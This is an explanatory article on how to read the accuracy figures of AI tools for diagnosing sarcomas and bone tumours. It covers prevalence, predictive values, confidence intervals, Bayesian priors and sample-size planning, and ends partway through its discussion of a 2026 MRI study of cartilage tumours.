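# AI for sarcoma and bone tumours: what accuracy figures from a few dozen patients can show about clinical use

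## Rare bone and soft-tissue tumours and how a diagnostic tool is scored

Sarcomas are cancers of bone or of soft tissue such as fat and muscle. They account for about 1% of all cancers. Hayes, Nixon and colleagues (2024), in *UK guidelines for the management of soft tissue sarcomas*, count about 80 types in the World Health Organization's 2020 classification. Benign tumours of the same tissues are far more common, and some look almost the same as sarcomas on a scan. Because of this resemblance, researchers have developed many AI tools to analyse the scans. Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025), in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, found 325 studies of such tools, 206 of them purely about diagnosis.

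Two of the harder pairs to tell apart occur in fat and cartilage. A lipoma is a benign fatty tumour, by far the most common soft-tissue mass of the limbs and trunk that family doctors see. An atypical lipomatous tumour (ALT) is much rarer and tends to be larger and deeper. It can recur after surgery and turn into a more dangerous cancer, though an ALT of the limbs hardly ever spreads to other organs without that change. In bone, an enchondroma is a benign cartilage tumour, and an atypical cartilaginous tumour (ACT) is a similar-looking one that can progress. Pathologists use the name ACT only for tumours of the limbs, and call the equivalent tumour of the pelvis, shoulder blade or skull a grade 1 chondrosarcoma, a low-grade cancer of cartilage. Gerrand, Amary and colleagues (2024), in *UK guidelines for the management of bone sarcomas*, warn doctors against overtreating the benign tumours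 and undertreating the malignant ones.

### How rare they are

The American Cancer Society's *Estimated Number of New Cancer Cases and Deaths by Sex, US, 2026* gives 13,910 new soft-tissue cancers and 4,110 new cancers of bones and joints. Together they make up 18,020 of 2,114,850 new cancers, which works out to 0.85%. The US registry rate for soft-tissue cancer is 3.5 new cases per 100,000 people a year, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance*. Primary bone cancers are rarer, at about 0.85 per 100,000 in Europe.

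Doctors in the UK diagnose about 5,900 sarcomas a year, roughly 5,200 in soft tissue and 700 in bone, according to the charity Sarcoma UK's *Sarcoma incidence and survival statistics in the UK*, which draws on national data from 2025. Hayes and colleagues give an older count of about 5,300, or 1.4% of UK cancers. Such shares depend on which tumours a registry includes. Hayes and colleagues include gastrointestinal stromal tumours, which arise in the wall of the gut and made up 20.2% of soft-tissue sarcomas in an English registry study for 2013–2017 that Sarcoma UK summarises.

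Each sarcoma subtype has even fewer patients. Leiomyosarcoma, a cancer of smooth muscle and the next most common type in that English study, accounted for 13.3% of 3,943 cases a year, or about 520 people (derived). About 580 people a year in England have a primary malignant bone tumour or a giant cell tumour of bone, and the health service sends them to five specialist centres for surgery. An even split would give each centre about 116 patients a year, of all tumour types and ages. A researcher at one centre who needs usable scans and confirmed diagnoses for a single tumour type may have to go back many years to find fifty patients.

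### From scan to biopsy to specialist centre

A family doctor may see one sarcoma in a career. Under the UK guidance that Hayes and colleagues describe, a doctor who finds an unexplained lump that is growing should consider an ultrasound scan within two weeks. If the ultrasound suggests sarcoma, or is unclear and the doctor is still worried, the patient has an urgent suspected-cancer appointment. MRI follows for most masses of the limbs and trunk, and CT for those at the back of the abdomen. The patient then has a core needle biopsy, in which a radiologist usually takes several thin cylinders of tissue through the skin. A specialist pathologist examines them, and a team of radiologists, surgeons, oncologists and pathologists decides on treatment.

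The path to diagnosis for bone tumours is similar and starts with an X-ray. A normal X-ray does not rule out bone cancer, so patients with persistent pain or a mass need an urgent MRI or a referral. Gerrand and colleagues insist on referral before biopsy, because a poor biopsy can lead to the loss of the limb or even of the chance of cure.

Most people on the suspected-sarcoma pathway turn out not to have a sarcoma. In NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, August 2025* (2025), 77 people on the pathway were told that month that they had cancer and 1,217 that they did not. The share with cancer was therefore 6.0% (derived), and the share with sarcoma may be lower, since the table does not separate sarcomas from other cancers. In *Assessing Unit Perspectives on Referrals to a Regional Bone and Soft Tissue*, Armitage, Subudhi and colleagues (2026) reviewed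 279 referrals to one service in the English Midlands between 2008 and 2017. Seven patients (2.5%) had a primary malignant bone tumour. In 129, specialists ruled out cancer from the examination and scans, without an invasive test.

An AI tool could inform several decisions, including whether to refer a patient and whether to biopsy a tumour. In *Clinical activity in general practice before sarcoma diagnosis*, an Australian cohort study, only one in five patients with bone sarcoma had an X-ray request from their family doctor, although bone pain was the most common complaint. Dossa, Elnekave and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis and treatment of primary soft tissue sarcomas*, already allow doctors to skip biopsy for superficial, purely fatty limb tumours of up to 10 cm with no suspicious features. Hinterwimmer, Consalvo and colleagues (2022), in *Applications of machine learning for imaging-driven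 diagnosis of musculoskeletal malignancies*, cite biopsy complication rates of 15–20%, and far higher rates outside specialist institutions.

The remaining choice for a tumour like an ACT is whether to operate or monitor it with repeat scans. Surgeons used to scrape out most ACTs, but many now wait. Coke, Ben-Gal and colleagues (*Transformation and Management of Long-Bone Atypical Cartilaginous Tumours*, 2025) saw no ACT turn into a more malignant tumour among 59 patients at a Scottish centre, but that is too few patients to rule out a rate of a few per cent.

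### One hundred invented patients

Suppose 100 people with a suspicious lump have a scan, and a tool flags some of them as having a sarcoma and clears the others. Biopsy later shows that 20 have a sarcoma and 80 have a benign tumour. A two-by-two table counts the patients in each of the four combinations of tool result and biopsy result.

| | Sarcoma | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 18 true positives | 8 false positives | 26 |
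| Tool clears | 2 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool clears, here 72 of 80, also 90%. Each uses only one column of the table. To interpret a result, a patient needs the predictive values, which use the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 18 of 26, or 69%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have it, 72 of 74, or 97%.

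Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the condition, 20% in this example. If prevalence changes while sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%, the predictive values change a lot. The following counts are for 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Missed | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
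| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 200 | 69% | 97% |
| 6% | 540 | 940 | 60 | 36% | 99.3% |
| 2.5% | 225 | 975 | 25 | 19% | 99.7% |

In the 6% row, which is close to the prevalence among NHS England referrals, almost two out of three flags are false alarms. At 50% prevalence, only one flag in ten is a false alarm. Studies often have a higher prevalence than clinics do. Hinterwimmer and colleagues list a 2019 study of soft-tissue tumours on MRI with 58 benign and 58 malignant cases, a far higher share of malignant cases than referral clinics see. A high negative predictive value at low prevalence can also mislead, because at 2.5% a doctor who cleared everybody without looking would be right about 97.5% of them.

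Treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed is a simplification. Specialist centres see mainly difficult tumours, while community ultrasound clinics see mostly plain lipomas and cysts, so the same tool may well have a different specificity in each setting.

Most tools produce a score, say from 0 to 100, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the tool flags a patient. Suppose the table of 100 patients came from a threshold of 50. At 30, the tool might flag 19 of the 20 sarcomas but also 24 of the 80 benign tumours, so sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 70%. At 70, it might flag 14 sarcomas and only 2 benign tumours, for a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97.5%. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of benign tumours wrongly flagged at every threshold.

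The AUC, the area under that curve, is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. Pairing each of the 20 sarcoma patients with each of the 80 others gives 1,600 pairs. If the sarcoma patient has the higher score in 1,504 of them, the AUC is 0.94. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The AUC covers every threshold, including ones no doctor would use, so a tool with a good AUC may still perform poorly at the threshold a clinic picks.

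### Which patients, and who decides what they had

Developers fit a tool to a training set, a group of patients whose scans and diagnoses go into the software. They then test it on other patients, called the test set. Scoring a tool on its training patients would overstate its accuracy, because a model with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of a few dozen people perfectly without learning anything that applies to other patients.

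When a study has few patients, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for training, so many researchers use cross-validation instead. They divide the patients into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served once as the test. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* (Ocak and Çatak, 2026) did this with 3,746 X-rays that were normal or showed a benign or malignant bone tumour. Each of the five rounds used about 2,571 images for training, 428 for deciding when to stop training and 749 for testing. When one person has several images, such as two X-rays of the same knee, putting one in the training set and another in the test set makes the test easier than it should be.

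Cross-validation at one hospital is a form of internal validation, which means testing on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. External validation means testing on patients from other hospitals, with different scanners and referral patterns. It is harder and less common. Of the 325 studies that Spaanderman and colleagues reviewed, 214 had a separate internal test set and 70 had external test data. The other 41 had no independent test or did not clearly describe one.

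Every score also depends on the reference standard, the method used to decide what a patient really has. For these tumours it is usually examination of tissue under a microscope, which can give the wrong answer. Dossa and colleagues report that core biopsy agrees with the final pathology on the type of sarcoma more than 80% of the time, but gets the grade (how aggressive the tumour looks) right in only 60–70% of cases. When the grade is wrong, it is usually too low because the needle missed the worst part of the tumour. A tool that correctly called such a tumour high-grade would be marked wrong if it were scored against the biopsy. Biopsy is also less reliable for grading cartilage tumours, on which Gerrand and colleagues note that specialists often disagree. Examining the whole tumour after surgery is a better standard, but it limits the study to patients whom surgeons chose to operate on.

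### Accuracy and clinical utility

Accuracy is the share of all patients that the tool classifies correctly, which is 90 of the 100 above. It is misleading when the condition is rare. A program that classified every NHS England referral as cancer-free would be 94% accurate but would find no cancers.

Ocak and Çatak report an accuracy of 96% and stress that their model called only one of 342 malignant tumours normal. That count leaves out malignant tumours that the model called benign, a mistake that could also send a patient home. The F1 score for the malignant class, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was lower, at 83.5%. The researchers also partly chose the mix of patients. They cut the normal X-rays from 6,992 to 1,879, which raised the share of malignant images from 3.9% (derived) to 9.1%. Most important, they cropped each tumour image around a box that radiologists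 had drawn. An X-ray from a family doctor's patient has no such box, and someone would have to find the lesion before drawing one. Ocak and Çatak make clinical use conditional on external validation.

Clinical utility means that patients end up better off because doctors used the tool, so it depends on what the doctors would have done otherwise. Suppose a clinic would biopsy all 100 invented patients without the tool. The tool clears 74 of them, who could then avoid a biopsy, but two of the 74 have a sarcoma. The harm to those two may be small if the clinic scans all 74 again after three months, but large if it discharges them.

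Suppose the same tool gives the same counts at a centre whose radiologists already recognise 70 of the benign tumours on sight and biopsy only the other 30 patients, ten of whom have benign tumours. If the tool's eight false alarms all fall among these ten, which is plausible because they are the hard cases, it spares two people a biopsy and misses two sarcomas. Its accuracy across all 100 patients is still 90%. Whether sparing some patients a biopsy justifies missing a sarcoma is a judgement about harm, which researchers can express as net benefit, the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, per patient.

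Spaanderman and colleagues, whose search ran to July 2024, found no product for these tumours on the US regulator's list of approved AI devices and consider the field to be at the proof-of-concept stage.

Chance also affects the result, since another 20 sarcoma patients might easily have produced 16 or 20 flags instead of 18. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the invented tool, an exact calculation from 18 flags in 20 patients gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 68% to 99%.

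## What a few dozen patients can and cannot show

The interval of 68% to 99% for 18 flags among 20 sarcomas comes from a simple model of chance. The model assumes the tool has a true sensitivity, s, which is the share of sarcomas it would flag if doctors could run it on every patient with one. Each of the 20 patients is then like one toss of a weighted coin that comes up "flagged" with probability s, so the total follows a binomial distribution. If s is 90%, the most likely total is 18, but only 29% of studies would get it. The tool would flag all 20 in 12% of studies, 19 in 27%, 17 in 19%, and 16 or fewer in 13%.

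The model assumes that the patients are independent, so two scans of one knee do not count as two tosses. It also assumes that the 20 patients are a random sample of those on whom doctors would use the tool. An interval built on this model accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. If the hospital contributed easy cases, or the pathologist got some diagnoses wrong, the true sensitivity may lie well outside the interval.

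### The textbook interval

Across many studies with n tumours each, the observed share flagged has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/n). When n is large the shares follow roughly a normal curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Nobody knows s, so the simplest recipe puts the observed share, p, in its place:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. For 18 of 20 the square root is 0.067, and 1.96 times that is 0.131, so the interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%, even though no tool can flag more than 100% of tumours. Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values but leaves the lower end at 76.9%, which is 7 to 9 percentage points higher than the lower end from better methods.

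The problem gets worse as the observed share approaches 100%. If the tool flags all 20 patients, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% flags all 20 in 12% of studies, and the Wald interval misses the true value in each of them. It also misses in the few studies with very low totals, so it contains the true value in 87.6% of studies instead of 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives an average of 85.1% for 20 patients across all possible true values (recall is the machine-learning name for sensitivity).

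A larger sample does not reliably fix the Wald interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true value for 100 patients. It does so 95.2% of the time if the true share is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. By symmetry, the same figures apply to sensitivities of 89.4% and 89.3% respectively. The percentage jumps because patients come in whole numbers. Brown and colleagues also checked textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe, such as expecting at least five successes and five failures, and found that those rules fail too. Studies of sarcoma tools often combine a small sample with a share close to 0 or 1, the two conditions that *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) identifies as hard for the normal approximation.

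### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The Wald interval takes its spread from the observed share, which is a poor guide to the spread when it sits near 100%. Wilson's method, published in 1927, uses the spread that each candidate value of s would itself produce. It keeps every s that satisfies

|p − s| ≤ z × √(s(1 − s)/n), where z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in s. With x for the number of tumours flagged, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

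[x + z²/2 ± z√n × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))] / (n + z²)

For 18 of 20 the equation is 23.84s² − 39.84s + 16.2 = 0, which gives an interval from 69.9% to 97.2%. An interval calculated this way can never go above 100%. Its midpoint is 83.6% rather than the observed 90%, roughly what the researcher would get by adding four imaginary patients, two flagged and two missed. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes this pull towards 50% as a bias that fades as the sample grows. In 1998 the statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned the adjustment into a shortcut by adding the four imaginary patients and applying the Wald formula to 20 of 24, which gives 68.4% to 98.2%.

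Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses the binomial distribution directly, without a normal approximation. The lower limit is 68.3%, the sensitivity at which a tool would flag 18 or more of 20 tumours in only 2.5% of studies. The upper limit is 98.8%, the sensitivity at which it would flag 18 or fewer in only 2.5% of studies. Rounded, these limits give the "exact" interval of 68% to 99% above.

Statisticians disagree about which of these intervals to prefer. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value in at least 95% of studies, whatever that value is. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals like this one for that reason. The guarantee makes the interval wider. If the true sensitivity is 90% and the study has 20 tumours, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains that value in 98.9% of studies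 and the Wilson interval in 95.7%. Brown and colleagues call the exact method "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson's for samples of 40 or fewer.

Wilson's method is less reliable for very accurate tools, though. If the true sensitivity is 99.2% and a study has 20 tumours, a single miss puts the whole interval below 99.2%, so the interval contains the true sensitivity in only 85% of studies.

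André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals, using outputs from 19 real models on 12 image-classification tasks. They fitted a distribution to each model's outputs, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. At ten cases, Wilson's interval contained it close to 95% of the time, compared with 91% and 88% for two versions of the bootstrap, which resamples the test patients. The Wald interval did poorly and the exact interval was too wide. Even with Wilson's method, accuracy remained very uncertain at ten cases, because the typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide.

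### Only the patients with the tumour count

The benign tumours in a study contribute nothing to its estimate of sensitivity. Among the 100 invented patients, the 20 with a sarcoma determine the sensitivity and the 80 with a benign tumour determine the specificity. The tool correctly classified 72 of those 80 as benign, so the exact interval for specificity is 81% to 96%, about half as wide as the one for sensitivity. Adding 900 more patients with benign tumours would bring the study to 1,000 patients, but the interval for sensitivity would still run from 68% to 99%.

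Overall accuracy can hide this. The tool classified 90 of the 100 patients correctly, with an exact interval of 82% to 95%. That looks good, but most of the precision comes from the benign tumours. The AUC has the same weakness, because its precision depends heavily on the smaller group.

The table gives the intervals for a tool that flags exactly 90% of the tumours in studies of different sizes.

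| Tumours flagged | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Width of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 55.5% to 99.7% | 38.6 points |
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 68.3% to 98.8% | 27.3 points |
| 45 of 50 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% | 17.0 points |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% | 11.9 points |
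| 360 of 400 | 87.1% to 92.9% | 86.7% to 92.6% | 86.6% to 92.8% | 5.9 points |

The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tumours, so going from 100 tumours to 400 halves it, and halving it again would take 1,600. The method used to calculate the interval matters a lot at 10 or 20 tumours but hardly at all at 400.

The row for 18 of 20 covers tools that a clinic would use very differently. At the lower end of the Wilson interval, the tool would miss 30 of every 100 sarcomas, and at the upper end it would miss three. A doctor might use a tool that misses three to help decide who can avoid a biopsy, but could hardly use one that misses 30 that way.

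### When the tool misses nothing

Small studies sometimes report a sensitivity of 100%. The Wald interval then has zero width and is no use, but the rule of three gives a quick estimate. If a tool misses none of n tumours, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n patients is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 20 tumours the rule gives 15%, and the exact calculation gives 13.9%. A tool that detects all 20 sarcomas in a study could therefore still have a true miss rate of about one in seven. These limits are one-sided. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 of 20 is a little wider, with a lower limit of 83.2% sensitivity.

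Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes about 60 tumours with no misses, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. A study with one miss in 60 can only rule out rates above about 8%. The same calculation applies to any event that a study did not observe. At one Scottish centre, no atypical cartilaginous tumour became more malignant among 59 patients, but the true rate over the same follow-up could have been as high as about 5%.

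### How often a weaker tool does as well

Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is 75%, so it misses one sarcoma in four. It would still have a 9.1% chance of flagging at least 18 of 20 sarcomas. About one in 11 studies of that size would therefore report a sensitivity of 90% or better for a tool that few doctors would want.

| True sensitivity | Chance of flagging at least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% |
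| 70% | 3.5% |
| 75% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 85% | 40% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

A tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would flag at least 18 of 20 tumours in about one study in five. Such lucky results are much rarer with more patients. A tool with a true sensitivity of 75% would flag at least 90 of 100 tumours in only about one study in 7,300.

Several teams usually work on the same problem, which makes it much more likely that at least one of them gets a lucky result. If ten teams each test a tool with a true sensitivity of 75% on 20 tumours, the chance that at least one tool flags 18 or more is 62%. Journals may be more likely to publish that team's paper than the other nine.

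### What the 95% refers to

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, defined their limits by what happens in repeated samples. A researcher who always predicts that the true share lies between the limits will be right in a stated percentage of cases, such as 95%. Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, and 1,000 hospitals each test it on 20 of their own sarcoma patients and compute a 95% Wilson interval. About 957 of the intervals will contain the true sensitivity, but no hospital can tell from its own data whether its interval does. André and colleagues likewise warn that coverage has no meaning for a single interval.

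In this framework, this tool's sensitivity is a fixed number and only the data vary, so "70% to 97%" does not mean that the sensitivity has a 95% probability of lying in that range, though it is very commonly read that way. The values inside the interval are also not equally well supported. A result of exactly 18 of 20 is about ten times as probable if the true sensitivity is 90% as it is if it is 70%.

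### A probability for the sensitivity itself

Doctors usually want to know how likely it is that a tool finds, for example, more than 80% of sarcomas. A confidence interval does not give that probability. Bayesian statistics can, if the researcher first states how plausible each possible sensitivity was before the study. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the data to give a new distribution, the posterior.

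For a proportion such as sensitivity, the posterior is easy to calculate if the prior is a beta distribution. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, which act like counts of flagged and missed tumours, so the researcher updates it by adding the study's flagged tumours to a and its missed tumours to b. The flat prior, which makes every sensitivity from 0% to 100% equally plausible, has a = 1 and b = 1. With 18 flagged tumours and 2 missed, the posterior has a = 19 and b = 3.

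With that posterior, the sensitivity has an 82% probability of exceeding 80% and a 7.5% probability of being under 75%. The probability that it exceeds the study's headline result of 90% is 35%, so the true figure is probably lower. The middle 95% of the posterior, called a credible interval, runs from 69.6% to 97.0%. This is almost the same as the Wilson interval, but here it is correct to say that, given the prior, the sensitivity has a 95% probability of lying inside.

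Most of the disagreement is over the choice of prior. With a flat prior, the average of the posterior is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86.4%. This follows the same pattern as Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that something that has happened m times in a row will happen again as (m + 1)/(m + 2). *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the rule back to Bayes, Price and Laplace and records the ridicule it met from John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others. One standing objection is that a flat prior is itself an opinion. It treats a sensitivity of 5% as just as plausible as one of 95%, which is hard to believe of a tool that its developers thought worth testing. Another is that a prior that is flat over sensitivities is not flat over the odds of a flag, even though someone who knows nothing about one knows nothing about the other.

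The Jeffreys prior, with a = ½ and b = ½, avoids the dependence on scale and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. For 18 of 20 it gives an interval of 71.6% to 97.9%. Brown and colleagues recommend it alongside Wilson's for small samples because its intervals also do well when judged over repeated studies, the ordinary standard. A researcher can therefore use it without accepting the Bayesian interpretation.

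People who already have an opinion of the tool will choose other priors, and with 20 tumours the choice changes the answer a great deal. The next table compares the flat prior with two invented ones. The sceptic has seen similar tools average 75% in outside tests and gives that experience the weight of 20 patients. The optimist expects 90% and gives that expectation the weight of ten patients.

| Prior | a and b before the study | Average sensitivity after 18 of 20 | Chance it exceeds 80% | Chance it exceeds 90% |
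|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 and 1 | 86.4% | 82% | 35% |
| Sceptical | 15 and 5 | 82.5% | 69% | 9% |
| Optimistic | 9 and 1 | 90.0% | 95% | 57% |

The chance that the tool finds more than 90% of sarcomas goes from 9% to 57% on the same data, depending on the prior. If the tool had flagged 360 of 400 tumours, the average estimates under the three priors would be 89.8%, 89.3% and 90.0%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

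Critics take the spread in the table as proof that the method is too subjective for medicine. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) reply that the usual alternative is to discard all earlier evidence, and suggest that objectivity could instead mean stating the prior openly, along with any allowance for differences between patient populations. They concede that the choice of prior is more subjective when the only earlier evidence is one development study in another population. This is common for sarcoma tools, and a prior built from the developers' own results would carry any overoptimism into the posterior. A reasonable compromise is to report the results from a flat prior and a sceptical prior together. If they lead to different decisions about biopsy, there are too few patients to settle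 the question.

### How many patients would be enough

Turning the Wald formula round gives the number of patients needed for a chosen precision. If L is the margin on either side of the estimate, then

patients with the tumour = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / L²

If a tool's expected sensitivity is 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 138 patients who have the disease (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). An average English specialist centre sees fewer bone tumours than that in a year, counting every type.

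The total also has to include the people without the tumour who are seen alongside those who have it. In 1996 the medical statistician Nancy Buderer accounted for them by dividing the number of patients needed with the tumour by its prevalence. For specificity, she divided the number needed without the tumour by one minus the prevalence. The table uses an assumed sensitivity and specificity of 90%, each to be estimated to within 5 percentage points.

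| Prevalence | Total patients for sensitivity | Total patients for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 277 | 277 |
| 20% | 692 | 173 |
| 6% | 2,305 | 148 |
| 2.5% | 5,532 | 142 |

If 6% of patients had cancer, close to the prevalence among NHS England referrals, the study would need almost two months of referrals from the whole country. A study that recruited only enough patients to estimate specificity would include about nine cancers.

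Malhotra and Indrayan (2010) point out in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* that halving the margin of error quadruples the number of patients needed, so a margin of 2.5 points would take about 553 tumours. They also cite a survey of diagnostic accuracy papers published in leading ophthalmology journals in 2005, in which one of 40 studies reported calculating its sample size beforehand.

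Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adding stored cases of the rare condition. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes such a plan for evaluating a test for respiratory infections. The planners assumed 90% sensitivity, a 5-point margin and an average prevalence of 10%, for which Buderer's method gives 1,383 participants. (The protocol reported 1,463, but the paper's recalculation did not reproduce that number.) Because an average prevalence does not guarantee enough cases of each infection, they planned to add archived and artificial samples of the rarer ones. Tumour researchers do something similar when they collect equal numbers of benign and malignant scans. This makes the sensitivity estimate more precise, but the prevalence is artificial, so the study's predictive values do not apply to a clinic.

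The formula requires a guess at the result, so a study planned for 90% that finds 80% will have a margin of error of almost 7 points instead of 5. It also relies on the Wald interval, which is too narrow near 100%. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) suggest aiming for intervals no wider than 10 points, the same as a 5-point margin. They apply the formula to a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. At one threshold they expect a sensitivity of 98.8%, and the formula gives a sample size of only 42 patients, 19 of whom would be expected to deteriorate. But if the model flagged all 19, the exact interval would run from 82% to 100%, which is 18 points wide.

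Whittle and colleagues warn about this weakness and report that the Agresti–Coull version also gives 42. That seems inconsistent with the Agresti–Coull interval, which starts at about 80% for 19 of 19. For tools with very high expected sensitivity, the rule of three is safer than the formula.

### Guidance for validating prediction models

Most AI tools for tumours produce a score or a risk, so guidance on validating clinical prediction models also applies to them. For years the usual advice was a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. An event is a patient who has the outcome, here a sarcoma. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached these figures in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from a large dataset and testing six published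 models on them. Even with 100 sarcomas, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 94%.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that such rules ignore the model and the setting. Their main worry is calibration, the agreement between the risks a model predicts and what happens to patients. They simulated 100 validation studies of the COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, assuming its predictions were perfectly calibrated. Across these studies, the observed share of patients who deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100% among those with a predicted risk of 90%, and from 0 to about 30% among those with a predicted risk under 5%. The low end matters most for a tool that might spare people a biopsy, because a doctor has to know whether a predicted risk of 4% is accurate.

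Riley and colleagues calculated that a study needs 949 patients, 408 of them with events, to estimate calibration precisely in this example. Estimating the AUC alone, with an interval 10 points wide, required 347 patients. *powerROC* (2025) recommends the same width. Whittle and colleagues later added calculations for predictive values. In the same COVID-19 example, estimating the negative predictive value at a threshold of 10% risk required 933 patients, because the model cleared few patients at that threshold and only cleared patients count towards this value. In the invented sarcoma clinic, 72 of the 74 cleared patients had a benign tumour. The exact interval for the negative predictive value is 91% to nearly 100%, so as many as nine in every 100 cleared patients might have a sarcoma.

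For AI tools that read medical images, André and colleagues found that classification typically needed about 250 cases to give a confidence interval 10 points wide. Buderer's formula gives nearly the same number, 246, for a proportion of 80%. André and colleagues found that outlining a structure on a scan needed only about 50 cases, probably because each outlined image gives far more information than a single right or wrong answer.

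The newest approach, from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, allows for uncertainty about the tool's performance by putting a prior on it and simulating many possible validation studies. Planners can then choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance of reaching the target precision. The older formulas treat performance as known and aim to reach that precision only on average. For the COVID-19 model, the new approach raised the requirement from 1,056 patients to 1,181.

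They also calculated how much a larger study would improve the eventual decision, measured in net benefit. Going from 522 patients to 1,181 added only 8.8% to the expected gain, so they settled on 522. For a 90% chance of correctly identifying the best strategy at a 20% risk threshold, whether that was using the model, treating everyone or treating no one, 306 patients were enough. These smaller sample sizes depend on a strong prior, which came from about 70,000 patients in eight UK regions. A tool trained on a few dozen sarcomas at one hospital has no comparable prior evidence. At a prevalence of 6%, a study of 306 patients would include about 18 people with the disease.

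## Cartilage tumours on MRI: a 2026 study with 23 atypical tumours

Enchondromas and atypical cartilaginous tumours (ACTs) often turn up on scans of a painful knee or shoulder that were ordered for some other reason. Doctors then have to decide which of the two the patient has. Joham, Woltsche and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas*, trained software to do this on MRI scans from one radiology centre in Graz, Austria. They report that it recognised 87% of the 23 ACTs in the study (95% confidence interval 67% to 96%), and conclude that MRI alone can separate the two tumours "with high accuracy".

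The study included 206 patients, of whom 23 had an atypical cartilaginous tumour (ACT), 104 had an enchondroma and 79 were controls with no tumour. The researchers started from 744 patients with cartilage tumours, took every ACT with a usable scan, and chose the enchondromas at random.

### From voxels to a diagnosis

The main tool builds on nnU-Net, a widely used program that sets up neural networks to outline structures on medical scans. The network labels each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, as enchondroma, ACT or other tissue. Joham and colleagues trained two versions. Scout, trained on all 206 scans, filters out those without a tumour. Specialist, trained only on the 127 scans with a tumour, then classifies the tumour as an ACT if the share of its voxels labelled as ACT is above a threshold.

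They compared this with radiomics, which computed 1,409 numerical features inside each tumour's outline and passed a selection of them to an ensemble of decision-tree models. With hand-drawn outlines, radiomics had an AUC of 0.93 and Specialist 0.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinics don't have hand-drawn outlines. With outlines drawn by Specialist, radiomics found 18 of the 23 ACTs instead of 20.

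The researchers tested the networks by five-fold cross-validation and pooled the predictions from all five rounds.

### Twenty of 23

Joham and colleagues report percentages, which can be converted to counts using the group sizes. A sensitivity of 87% among 23 atypical cartilaginous tumours (ACTs) means that 20 were correctly identified, and 93% of 104 enchondromas means that 97 were. These counts also reproduce the paper's predictive values of 74% for ACT and 97% for enchondroma.

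| | ACT | Enchondroma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
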